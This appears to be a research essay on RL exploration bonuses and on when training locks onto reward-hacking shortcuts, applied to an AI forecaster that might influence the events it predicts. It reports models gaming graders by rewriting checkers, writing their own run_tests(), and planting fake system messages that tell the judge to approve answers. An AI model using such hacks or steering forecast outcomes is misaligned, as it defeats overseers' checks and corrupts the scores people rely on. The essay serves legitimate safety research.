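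On Montezuma's Revenge, RND reached an average score of 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same training method without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. It was good at local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but poor at long plans. To finish the first level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier ones, which it did only rarely and by accident. Newer methods still build on RND. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) keeps the mechanism but replaces the single random network with a distribution of them. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the fading bonus as a serious drawback, since the second network eventually adapts so well that little bonus is left anywhere.

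### A television with a remote control

An agent rewarded for surprise can get trapped watching a television that shows random static, because it can never predict the next image and so can collect reward indefinitely. This is called the *noisy-television problem*. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine.

Inverse-dynamics features offer some protection against a television that changes by itself, because the picture contains no information about what the agent did. The protection fails if the agent can change the channel with a remote control. To tell whether the agent pressed the button, the inverse model has to detect whether the channel changed, so the features have to represent the channel. If the next channel is random, the forward model can't learn to predict it. With ten equally likely channels, each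 press produces ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, of surprise, however long the model trains.

In the large-scale curiosity study, Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last. An agent without curiosity never found it, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television whose channel the agent could change. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-dynamics and random features, although some runs still learned to reach the goal after enough training. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites this as evidence that inverse-dynamics curiosity is vulnerable to noise that the agent can trigger.

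An agent can also find an unintended equivalent of this remote control. In the RND experiments, the Atari games randomly repeated the agent's last action. An agent that received a bonus for forward-model errors learned to move back and forth across the boundary between two rooms, where a single repeated step decided which room it would see next. It scored 400 points on Montezuma's Revenge, far below the agent with no bonus.

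RND avoids this trap because it predicts a fixed function of the current observation, not a random next step. *How to Stay Curious* reports that count-based methods reliably avoid noisy televisions in small grid worlds, while Pathak and colleagues say that such methods suffer from the problem too. These claims can both be right, because a television with ten channels soon becomes familiar, but one that shows a new picture every time keeps producing observations with a count of zero, unless the density model treats all static as alike. RND has a similar weakness if its second network fails to generalise across the pictures.

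If a search engine returns different pages each time, a forecaster with tools would keep getting surprising results by repeating a vague query, somewhat like an agent changing channels on a television with a remote control. The forecaster's repeated searches would have almost no effect on the event it is forecasting.

### Learning and control

*Information gain* pays for a change in the learner's beliefs, so randomness it already understands earns nothing. The learner holds a probability distribution over ways the world might work. After each observation it updates the distribution, and the reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. *VIME* (2016) applies this to simulated robots, with a neural network whose uncertain weights represent the learner's beliefs about its surroundings. As *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model*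 (2018) writes it, the total reward is

task reward + η × KL(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before)

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that running a fan raises the chance of a warm reading from 50% to 95% and that it does nothing. One reading with the fan running gives the forecaster an average of 0.14 nats of information about which is true. However often it runs the fan, the expected total can't exceed its initial uncertainty of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A reward for information gain would therefore encourage a learner to find out whether an action has an effect, but the reward would run out once the learner knew.

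Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for their density models, the information gained from an observation is at most 1/N, where N is the observation's pseudo-count. A bonus based on 1/√N therefore shrinks more slowly than one based on information gain, and leads to more exploration.

*Empowerment* pays for influence itself. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed it in 2005 as a general measure of how much control an agent has. It treats the world as a communication channel that carries a signal from the agent's actions A to its later observations S:

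empowerment = max I(A; S)

I(A; S) is the mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about the action from the observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent whose actions make no visible difference has an empowerment of zero. An agent with a switch that reliably turns a light on or off has an empowerment of one bit, or 0.69 nats.

Empowerment is a maximum over the ways an agent could choose its actions, so it counts influence that the agent rarely uses. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks evenly among them, it rarely takes the odd action, and the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats. Empowerment is still 0.69 nats, because the agent could split its choices equally between the odd action and the other 99. *Changing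 the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that empowerment depends on the agent's potential actions, not its actual ones, so a learner can earn the full empowerment reward for standing next to a lever it never uses.

A fan that raises the chance of a warm reading from 50% to 95% gives a forecaster 0.14 nats of empowerment over that reading, while a search query gives it almost none. But *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) stresses that influence counts towards empowerment only if the agent can observe it. A forecaster whose rollout ends before the reading arrives would get no empowerment reward for changing the reading, though it might get some for making the tool respond.

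Empowerment does not reward noise. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* found that an unpredictable agent nearby lowers another agent's empowerment, which led simulated agents to keep away from each other. Calculating empowerment exactly takes so much compute that developers would have to approximate it in practice.

The methods treat a lever and a television differently once the learner knows them well:

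| Reward | What it pays for | Familiar lever that works | Television with a remote control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based bonus | Rare observations | Fades as 1/√N | Fades if the pictures repeat |
| Prediction error | Surprise | Falls to whatever the model still cannot predict | Lasts |
| RND | Unfamiliar observations | Fades | Fades if the network generalises |
| Information gain | Learning | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |
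| Empowerment | Control | Lasts | Pays for the choice to press, not for the randomness |

### Inspecting an alarm or playing with a display

An agent's observations can be varied and under its control yet useless as evidence. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show this with a small environment in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice. If it *inspects*, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off its display. If it *plays*, the machine doesn't reveal this, but the display stays on and responds to its buttons. Each press shows a digit that the agent controls and a colour that the machine picks by a fair coin toss. The agent knows this rule from the start. In both modes it can hear the alarm but cannot affect when it rings.

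Viteri and colleagues compare the two choices by asking whether an agent that made one could simulate the record it would have got from the other. An agent that inspected can simulate a record of playing by copying down what it heard from the alarm, making up button presses and tossing coins for the colours. An agent that played can't reliably simulate the inspection result, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later or might never ring. The agent's best guess at the result is wrong half the time in at least one possible world. Inspecting is therefore strictly better exploration, even though its record looks duller.

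Viteri and colleagues then worked out which choice maximises each reward.

| Reward | Choice that maximises it |
|---|---|
| Count-based bonus, 64 steps or more | Play |
| Surprise (negative log probability), discounted | Play |
| Empowerment, discounted or averaged over time | Play |
| Information gain, discounted | Inspect |
| Squared change in beliefs (Brier gain), discounted | Inspect |

The count-based result arises because the bonus for an observation shrinks each time that observation repeats. An agent that inspects sees the same blank observation at nearly every step, so it earns at most about 65 over 1,000 steps. An agent that plays can spread its observations over several labels and earn at least 85. Over an unlimited time both totals are infinite, so the bonus no longer favours either choice.

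A surprise reward gives the agent one bit for every coloured digit, indefinitely, although there is nothing left to learn about the colours. It also rewards the agent for remaining ignorant about the alarm, because skipping the inspection makes the alarm more surprising. At the first moment when the alarm could ring, the playing agent expects 0.81 bits of surprise and the inspecting agent expects 0.5.

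Empowerment favours play because the agent can choose the digit, which is worth one bit every other step, or an average of half a bit per step.

Information gain correctly ranks inspection higher, but by a narrow margin. Both agents' average uncertainty about when or whether the alarm rings eventually shrinks to zero, so both gain two bits in total. Inspection scores higher only because it provides some of that information sooner, and the two choices tie if rewards far in the future count as much as immediate ones. Viteri and colleagues prove that when the number of possible worlds is finite and each has some prior probability, total information gain and total Brier gain always rank strictly better exploration higher, so this tie cannot occur.

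Two other measures of changing beliefs, based on the absolute change in probabilities and on the Hellinger distance, are less reliable. They too rank inspection highest here, but in another example they rank learning three unknown bits one at a time above learning four at once, because several small changes add up to a larger total than one large change.

All of these results concern optimal policies, which Viteri and colleagues calculated exactly from known rules without training a learner. A real learner might stop far short of the optimum, or might happen to inspect early and learn the answer on the way. The count-based bonus they studied also uses a simple tally of four labels, not a model of images. The results establish the direction in which further optimisation would push a learner.

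A forecaster can influence the display, but doing so doesn't affect its forecasting score. Suppose it must forecast, just after startup, whether the alarm will ever ring. Inspecting would cut its Brier loss from 0.25 to zero. Playing for 1,000 steps would bring at least 20 more in count bonuses than inspecting, so playing would give the higher total reward unless the developers multiplied the bonus by about 0.012 or less. Rewards for novelty and control can therefore draw a learner towards things it can influence but away from the event it is supposed to forecast, and from any means of influencing that event.

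### Surprising events and accurate forecasts

Accuracy scores and surprise rewards pull in opposite directions on the event itself. If a curiosity model accurately predicts an event with probability q, its expected squared error is q(1 − q), the same as the Brier loss of an accurate forecast. With a curiosity weight of c, the expected total reward is

−q(1 − q) + c × q(1 − q) = −(1 − c) × q(1 − q)

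For a lever that raises the event's chance from 50% to 95%, the gain falls from 0.2025 to 0.2025 × (1 − c), where c is the weight. A weight of 0.1 reduces the gain by only 10%. At a weight of 1 the gain is zero, and above 1 the learner would do best by giving every event a 50% chance of happening.

While the curiosity model is still learning, the effect runs the other way. The fan in the first example raises the chance of a warm reading from 30% to 95%. Before the curiosity model has learned this, it predicts 30% whether or not the fan runs. Its expected error is 0.21 with the fan off and 0.47 with the fan on, so curiosity adds 0.26c to the reward for running the fan. Once the model has learned what the fan does, its expected error with the fan on falls to 0.0475, and curiosity subtracts 0.1625c. The change from adding to subtracting happens when the model predicts about a 55% chance of a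 warm reading after the fan has run. The curiosity reward therefore helps a learner discover the fan's effect, but later slightly discourages it from running the fan.

In a system like FutureWorld, a bonus for surprise at the outcome would have little effect on training. All four rollouts on a question share one outcome, so if the curiosity model makes the same prediction for all of them, they receive the same bonus, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. A tool's response belongs to a single rollout, so surprise at it can earn that rollout a bonus the others don't get. A rollout that runs the fan and gets a surprising response is therefore credited before the reading comes in.

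### A lever's reward as its novelty fades

The bonus Bellemare and colleagues used shows how novelty and the score combine as a lever is used repeatedly. Suppose the density model treats each use of the lever as the same kind of event, so that the pseudo-count equals the number of earlier uses. The lever is again worth 0.2025 with a matching forecast and nothing with a forecast of 0.5.

| Use of the lever | Novelty bonus | Total gain, forecast of 0.5 | Total gain, forecast of 0.95 |
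|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| 2nd | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.252 |
| 11th | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.218 |
| 101st | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.208 |
| 1,001st | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.204 |

The first time the learner uses the lever, most of the gain comes from novelty. By the second use, most of it comes from the score, provided the forecast matches. The bonus has its most distinctive effect in the third column, where it rewards using the lever before the learner has discovered that it should also raise its forecast. The learner would earn the same bonus for using a useless tool, and the reward for using that tool would then fall to zero.

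Under the plain policy gradient, this bonus hardly speeds up learning because it nearly vanishes long before a lever becomes common. With 256 rollouts per step and a learning rate of 1, a lever with a 0.1% chance of being used at first needs about 10,000 uses to reach 50%. Over those uses, the score contributes about 2,025 in total and the bonus about 10.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can change this completely. If all eight rollouts forecast 0.5 and only one runs the fan, they all have the same Brier score. The novelty bonus is then almost the only difference between their rewards, so even a tiny bonus gives the rollout with the fan the maximum advantage of about 2.47. In practice forecasts vary, which limits the effect. If they have a standard deviation of 0.07 around 0.5, the scores also vary by about 0.07. The bonus for the first use of the fan would clearly stand out, but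 the bonus for the second would be smaller than this variation.

The bonus lasts longer if the density model treats repeated uses as different things. A forecaster that answers questions about hundreds of cities might find a different fan, with a different name, at each station. It would receive a bonus of 0.5 for every fan if the density model compared exact text, but only for the first if the model treated all fans as the same thing.

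A novelty bonus should matter most when influencing an event takes several steps. If a forecaster has to find a control panel, open it and select a device, the score rewards it only after the last step, whereas a novelty bonus can reward each new screen along the way. Burda and colleagues describe the temporary rewards in RND as stepping stones to nearby new states, and in Montezuma's Revenge such rewards helped the agent get through stretches of hundreds of steps with no points. However, the agent's failure to save its keys suggests that these rewards don't help when the learner has to give up an immediate reward for a later one.

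The bonus can also draw a learner back to risky situations after it has found the useful ones. Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often spent its time jumping over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach and survive. A way to influence events that works only occasionally, or that developers usually block, might stay novel for the same reason.

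### Curiosity about text

Researchers have adapted most of these rewards to language models. Yang and colleagues compare six such methods in their survey:

| Method | What it measures | How it uses the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| CDE | How improbable the response was to the model, and how much several value estimates disagree | Bonus for both |
| CD-RLHF | Error of a forward model | Bonus on tokens outside the most likely few |
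| i-MENTOR | Prediction error over a whole line of reasoning | Bonus on incorrect attempts only |
| MERCI | Pseudo-count of a whole line of reasoning | Penalty for repetition |
| DACE | The model's certainty | Penalty on hard problems, bonus on easy ones |
| INTUITOR | The model's certainty | The only reward |

MERCI obtains its counts from a *coin-flipping network*. Each time the model produces a line of reasoning, the software assigns it a random +1 or −1, and the network learns to predict that number. After the same line of reasoning has appeared n times, the best prediction is the average of its n assigned numbers, and the square of that average has an expected value of 1/n. The network's squared output therefore estimates 1/n without a stored tally.

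It is hard to say how much these methods help because, according to Yang and colleagues, nobody has tested them on a shared benchmark. Yang and colleagues also say it is unclear whether pseudo-counts and prediction errors capture meaningful novelty in reasoning. Most methods also fix the size of the bonus in advance, and that size may not suit other tasks or later stages of training.

A language model that only writes text cannot have the noisy-television problem in its usual form. Each token it writes is added to the text so far, so the only randomness is in the model's own choices. Burda and colleagues warn in the large-scale study that an agent which is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress. Yang and colleagues describe this weakness in methods that work token by token, where a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherently.

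A bonus for improbable wording would do very little to encourage use of a lever, for the same reason as a bonus on average entropy. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a tool call with a probability of 0.1% adds only about 0.007 nats of surprise per token, and slightly odder phrasing could easily add as much. Methods that judge a whole attempt could give the tool call more weight, but only if they measure the novelty of what the agent did as well as what it wrote. i-MENTOR rewards exploration only in incorrect attempts, a rule that has no exact equivalent for probabilities. If a developer adapted it to reward only badly scored forecasts, the bonus would encourage use of the lever while the forecast did not yet match the outcome, and would mostly stop once using the lever began to improve the score.

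## Does the frequency of a shortcut predict whether training will lock onto it?

The best measurements come from studies of reward hacking, in which language models exploited faults in how software scored their mathematics, code or short texts. None of the models forecast events or could influence them. The results are therefore evidence about how training affects a rare behaviour that earns reward, but much weaker evidence about forecasters.

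Within a single training run, a shortcut's frequency multiplied by its chance of earning reward predicts well which shortcut takes hold first. Frequency predicts much less reliably when a shortcut will take hold, or whether it will before training ends, across runs that differ in task, learning rate or question order.

### Which shortcut comes first

Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's *exposure* as the number of rewarded samples of it that they expect in each training step:

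exposure = N × p × a

N is the number of responses per step, p is the *propensity* (the probability that the starting policy produces the pattern in one response), and a is the share of cases in which the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the model writes 1% of the time and the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of 1.28.

To vary p independently of a, the researchers chose 14 patterns, ranging from a lone opening brace to a fake system message telling the judge to approve the answer, and measured how often each judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems. They then took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced some with the patterns, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They made three starting policies this way, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third.

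They trained 36 models against seven judges, starting 33 of the models from seeded policies. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test answers that used it, were wrong and got past the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the one the model produced most often in two.

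Those 12 runs began from just three starting policies, and the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Six further runs avoid both problems. Each had its own starting policy, with two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and the researchers chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. Exposure was right all six times. Two of the runs went as follows:

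| Run | Pattern | Propensity | Accepted by judge | Exposure | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lone opening brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| A | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| B | Unsupported claim to be correct | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

Exposure has a smaller lead when the task is to tell exploited patterns from unexploited ones across the 24 runs with the four main judges. For a randomly chosen pattern of each kind, ranking by exposure puts the exploited one higher 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the judge's acceptance rate alone and 85% for propensity alone.

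Exposure also predicted timing. Across the 12 first exploits, the onset was close to

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

The formula predicts onset at step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 67 for an exposure of 4. This is close to the 1/p relationship that the plain policy gradient predicts for an action with a small probability p. Before onset, each winning pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses. If patterns need roughly the same number of rewards to reach onset, the one that collects them fastest will reach it first. The formula gives only a rough estimate, with a 90% range from about half the predicted step to nearly twice it.

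### After the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might do after finding a loophole. In two runs they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and training still locked onto the same pattern as before. In the other two they blocked the pattern that training had originally locked onto. Another pattern took its place, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

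Exposure predicted the new winner in three of the four runs. In the fourth it pointed to the fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge also accepted 26% of the model's ordinary answers, so a response with the fake message was hardly better than average. Under GRPO, the expected push per sample is roughly

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the acceptance rate of the policy's answers in general. For the fake message this is 0.09. For the pattern that did win, a claim that the answer is correct because of some advanced method, it is 0.80.

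In six runs, training locked onto one exploit and later moved to a second, which the judge accepted more often than the first in every case. Once the first exploit makes up most of the responses in each group, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate. Only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can then become more common, and only if the policy still samples it. In one run, the policy had stopped producing the pattern with the higher acceptance rate by that point, and the first exploit remained.

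A forecaster could go through the same sequence. Suppose it often uses a weak lever that raises an event's chance from 50% to 80%, and seldom uses a strong one that raises it to 95%. If its forecasts match these probabilities, its expected Brier loss is 0.16 with the weak lever and 0.0475 with the strong one. Training might reinforce the weak lever first because the forecaster uses it more, but switching to the strong one would still reduce the expected loss by about 0.11.

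### Competition from honest answers

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, which the starting model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never took hold, although the judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets. In a group of eight with acceptance rate q, an accepted answer has an advantage of

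√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones. The advantage was therefore 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small study by a company that offers hosted training, found that easy tasks can encourage a shortcut too. The researchers asked a one-billion-parameter model to write short texts under rules such as "do not use any commas". They also rewarded it for using the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. If h is the weight on the hidden reward, the total was

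(1 − h) × score on the visible rules + h × (1 if "silver" appears, otherwise 0)

Keeping the prompts and the hidden reward fixed, they changed how the visible rules were scored.

| Visible score | How it behaved | Steps until half of responses used "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one rule | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
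| Average over all rules | Rose gradually | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose gradually | 77 |

The shortcut spread fastest when the model could not improve its visible score, either because it was stuck at zero or because it was already perfect. Banning the letter "v", which "silver" contains, also encouraged the shortcut. The ban made the visible score harder to raise than the hidden reward. Prime Intellect reports one figure per setting, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

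The two studies have different results on easy tasks because their shortcuts are rewarded differently. A mathematics trick replaces the answer and receives at most the reward for a correct answer, so it has no advantage in a group where the other answers are correct. The word "silver" adds reward on top of the reward for a good answer. When every response already has a perfect visible score, only that word makes their rewards differ.

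Influencing an event can give a forecaster a lower loss than the best honest forecast, but only if the event is uncertain. Raising an event's chance from 5% to 95% saves nothing, because an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.0475 at either probability. Uncertain events are therefore the forecaster's hard problems, and unlike hard mathematics problems, they can stay hard however well the model learns.

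### The same starting rate with different onsets

*SimHack* covers 325 training runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the model was told in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, and it could get full reward by writing its own version of that function. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked. Runs that started with a higher rate of hacking did not reliably reach onset sooner, and the same policy reached it at very different times under different training settings.

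This is compatible with the results on mathematics judges, because Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within a run, where every pattern shares the same learning rate, problems and model, while *SimHack* compares runs in which these differ.

One such difference is the number of rollouts. The standard setting was 16 rollouts on each of 16 problems, and raising it to 32 or 64 rollouts per problem made the onset earlier, because 64 rollouts give four times as many chances per step as 16 to sample a rare hack. Larger groups did worse in the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, but the total number of rollouts was fixed there, so the two results don't conflict.

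The order of the training questions affected when hacking began. *SimHack* built a simulator from a few runs of the small model, used it to choose four orderings for the larger model, and then trained on them. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four standard orderings, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it began. Hacking began relatively early with an easy-to-hard order, which developers often use. *SimHack* suggests that this order groups the hard problems at the end, where few correct answers compete with the hack.

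Whether a hack spread also depended on more than how common it was. In a second environment, the prompt showed a few example tests, and passing those alone earned full reward. Many responses passed them with incorrect algorithms and far fewer hard-coded the expected outputs, yet hard-coding came to dominate. This is possibly because hard-coding transfers easily: a model can do it for any problem, while the incorrect algorithms differ from problem to problem.

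Chance also accounts for some of the variation. When the researchers split ten runs of the same recipe into two sets of five, the sets' median onsets differed by an average of 23.5%. The simulator's error was 11.3%. Repeated runs agreed exactly at one setting, a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of the usual 0.00007. This is probably because hacking typically never reached half of rollouts at that rate, in which case the researchers recorded the last step as the onset.

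A shortcut can also become more common for reasons unrelated to its own reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave a four-billion-parameter model a bonus for a planted feature, such as praising its own answer or using a certain phrase. In six of eight settings the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. Blessing phrases in medical answers were about equally common in good and bad ones, and the model was exploiting them by step 68. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, and the model did not exploit it until step 460 or later. With only six cases, this evidence is suggestive at best.

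For a forecaster, the analogous case would be a way to influence the event through a tool that careful research also uses. If rollouts with more tool calls tend to produce better forecasts, training will make tool calls more common in general, and accidental influence may become more common too.

In the other two settings, the model never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced the features too rarely, but they did not test this by training for longer. More than tripling the bonus for a favoured phrase in medical answers, from 0.3 to 1.0, only roughly halved the time before the model began exploiting it, from 133 steps to 70.

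There are also warning signs besides how often a model currently hacks. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked a score obtained by probing a model directly, alongside its hacking rate during training. A higher score predicted more hacking later, even at checkpoints where the model still hacked rarely. On average, the score crossed its threshold at about step 124, some 40 steps before the hacking rate reached 25%.

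### Where the starting rate comes from

The rate at which a model uses a shortcut when training starts can come from earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it could reach, or rewrite the checker to accept anything. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the check, but about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, passed by cheating.

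Without this fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. With it, several of the others did too. One seven-billion-parameter model went from hacking in close to 0% of its answers at the start of reinforcement learning to 96% by the end. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples beforehand, hacking stayed near zero throughout. In a separate test, they kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. Hacking started later with 5% than with 10% or 20%.

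The examples also affected which hack the model used. The fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model almost always rewrote the checker, while a three-billion-parameter model that had seen no such examples changed the target. Other differences between models mattered too, since Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to hack even after fine-tuning on the same examples.

The developers of a forecaster could make the same mistake. If they collected transcripts from a stronger forecaster and kept those with the best Brier scores, they would favour transcripts in which the stronger forecaster had influenced the event it was predicting. Fine-tuning on these would raise the new model's propensity to influence events, even though it had not yet influenced any.

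The prompt also affects propensity. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, across many attempts to train Qwen 3 models to learn exploits on about 750 programming problems, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Inability does not fully explain this. After fine-tuning on examples of other exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded on about 35% of new exploit types when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%. The exposure formula should therefore use the rate under the training prompt, which can be far below what the model could do if asked.

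Lyu and colleagues cite another test environment, CATCH, in which programmers had built loopholes into coding tasks. There too, how inclined the model was to hack at the start and how hard it was to earn reward honestly both affected when hacking emerged.

Very low propensities are difficult to measure. Finding no examples in 4,000 responses shows only that the rate is probably below 0.075%. In later work, EleutherAI tried to estimate low rates with a method called importance sampling. The researchers began a model's reasoning with text likely to lead to an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the first checkpoint, direct sampling found just two exploits, a rate of 0.029%. The importance-sampling estimate was about 100,000 times too low.

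The method failed because it looked for deliberate exploits. At an early checkpoint, 35 of the 56 exploits followed reasoning that never mentioned exploiting anything, and the model seemed to produce them by accident. Much later in training, only a sixth of exploits were like this. EleutherAI trained this model by fine-tuning on exploits, so the same progression might not occur in reinforcement learning. If it did, a developer who searched a forecaster's reasoning for plans to influence events could miss the first times it did so, for example by turning on a fan just to check that the tool works.

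### Is any shortcut too rare to learn?

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor" for hacks. In this part of the study, the researchers asked the one-billion-parameter model to write a story about an ancient forest, gave it no formatting rules, and rewarded a different hidden word in each run.

| Hidden word | Share of stories at the start | Steps until half of stories used it |
|---|---|---|
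| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Forgotten" began about 17 times as common as "ocean" and took off four times as fast. If speed were proportional to the starting rate, it would have taken off about 17 times as fast. The fourfold difference is close to the square-root relationship that Bay and Yearick derived for large groups. The rarest rates are uncertain, however. All six percentages match whole counts out of 640 stories. If they came from a sample of that size, "Tuesday" appeared only once, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%.

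The unseeded runs of Lyu and colleagues seem to show the opposite, since no pattern took hold in any of them. But they differed from the "Tuesday" run in almost every respect that matters:

| | Unseeded mathematics runs | "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 0.011% for all 14 patterns together | 0.16% |
| Responses per step | 256 | 128 |
| Exposure | Below 0.03 | About 0.2 |
| Steps | 300 | 100 |
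| Rewarded responses over the run, at the starting rate | At most 8 | About 20 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Competing ways to earn reward | Correct answers | None from formatting rules |

"Tuesday" had at least seven times the exposure and 100 times the learning rate. That gap is large, even though the learning rates may not be directly comparable. Developers often use higher rates when they train only a small set of added parameters (a method called LoRA), and neither group specifies whether it did. The story runs also used a single prompt, so everything the model learned about the word applied to the next story.

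The timing formula from the mathematics runs predicts that the unseeded models would have started exploiting tricks after about 11,000 steps. This prediction uses an exposure of 0.028, which assumes that the judge accepts every trick. It is a long extrapolation, because the formula is based on exposures of about 2 and above, but it is enough to show that 300 steps without exploitation is not evidence that exploitation would never begin.

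"No rarity floor" would cover almost anything a language model could write, because the model gives nearly every string some probability above zero. But a real run samples only a limited number of outputs, and a word with a rate of one in a million would probably never appear in the 12,800 stories of a 100-step run. Competition can also make a rare behaviour rarer, as it did in the puzzles where training kept rewarding the familiar key. Training will not lock onto a shortcut if the run ends, or the policy stops sampling the shortcut, before it has received enough reward.

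### The exposure of a lever

For a lever, the chance of earning reward splits into two parts, because the predictor must also change its forecast:

exposure = N × u × m × w

N is the number of scored rollouts per step on questions where a lever is available, and u is the probability that the policy uses it. m is the probability that the forecast then matches, and w is the probability that the event turns out as forecast.

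FutureWorld scores about 1,280 rollouts on time each day. Suppose that every question gave the agent a way to influence the event, that the agent used it in 0.1% of rollouts and raised its forecast in half of those, and that the event then followed 95% of the time. Training would reward this about 0.6 times a day, or about five times over eight days. If only one question in ten offered such influence, the eight-day total would be about 0.5. By comparison, the mathematics tricks needed at least 234 rewarded responses before they took hold, and the rare action in the puzzles needed about 35 successful groups for an even chance of taking hold.

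Judging levers by exposure alone would overrate weak ones, for the same reason that it overrated the fake system message. A lever that raises the chance from 50% to 60% has a w of 0.6, not far below the strong lever's 0.95. But it loses to the honest forecast 40% of the time, so its wins minus its losses are only 0.2, compared with 0.9 for the strong lever.

The experiments changed propensity through fine-tuning examples, prompts and the choice of keyword, so the effect of an exploration bonus has to be inferred from the formula. The bonuses act on different terms:

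| Term | Entropy bonus | Novelty or curiosity reward | More rollouts per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, scored rollouts | No change | No change | Rises |
| u, use of the lever | Rises a little, mainly because the policy keeps its variety for longer | Rises while the lever's effects are new | No direct change |
| m, matching forecast | More high forecasts, but also more low ones | Early uses earn reward even without a match | No direct change |
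| w, event follows | No change | No change | No change |

If onset time is inversely proportional to exposure, a bonus that made the policy use a lever ten times as often would make onset come about ten times sooner. Whether that matters depends on how late onset would otherwise be. For the unseeded mathematics models, a tenfold increase in use would move the extrapolated onset from 11,000 steps to about 1,000, still well beyond the end of a 300-step run. Bringing it within the run would take about a 34-fold increase. A lever that would otherwise take hold at step 400 would need only a small increase to do so within the run.

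An entropy bonus can also matter after a policy has learned its first exploit. In one of the mathematics runs, an exploit that earned more reward vanished and could no longer take over, because the policy had stopped sampling it. If the bonus were strong enough to keep such behaviours in use, a forecaster that had settled on a weak way to influence events could still find a stronger one.

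## Does wider exploration find more exploits, or fewer?

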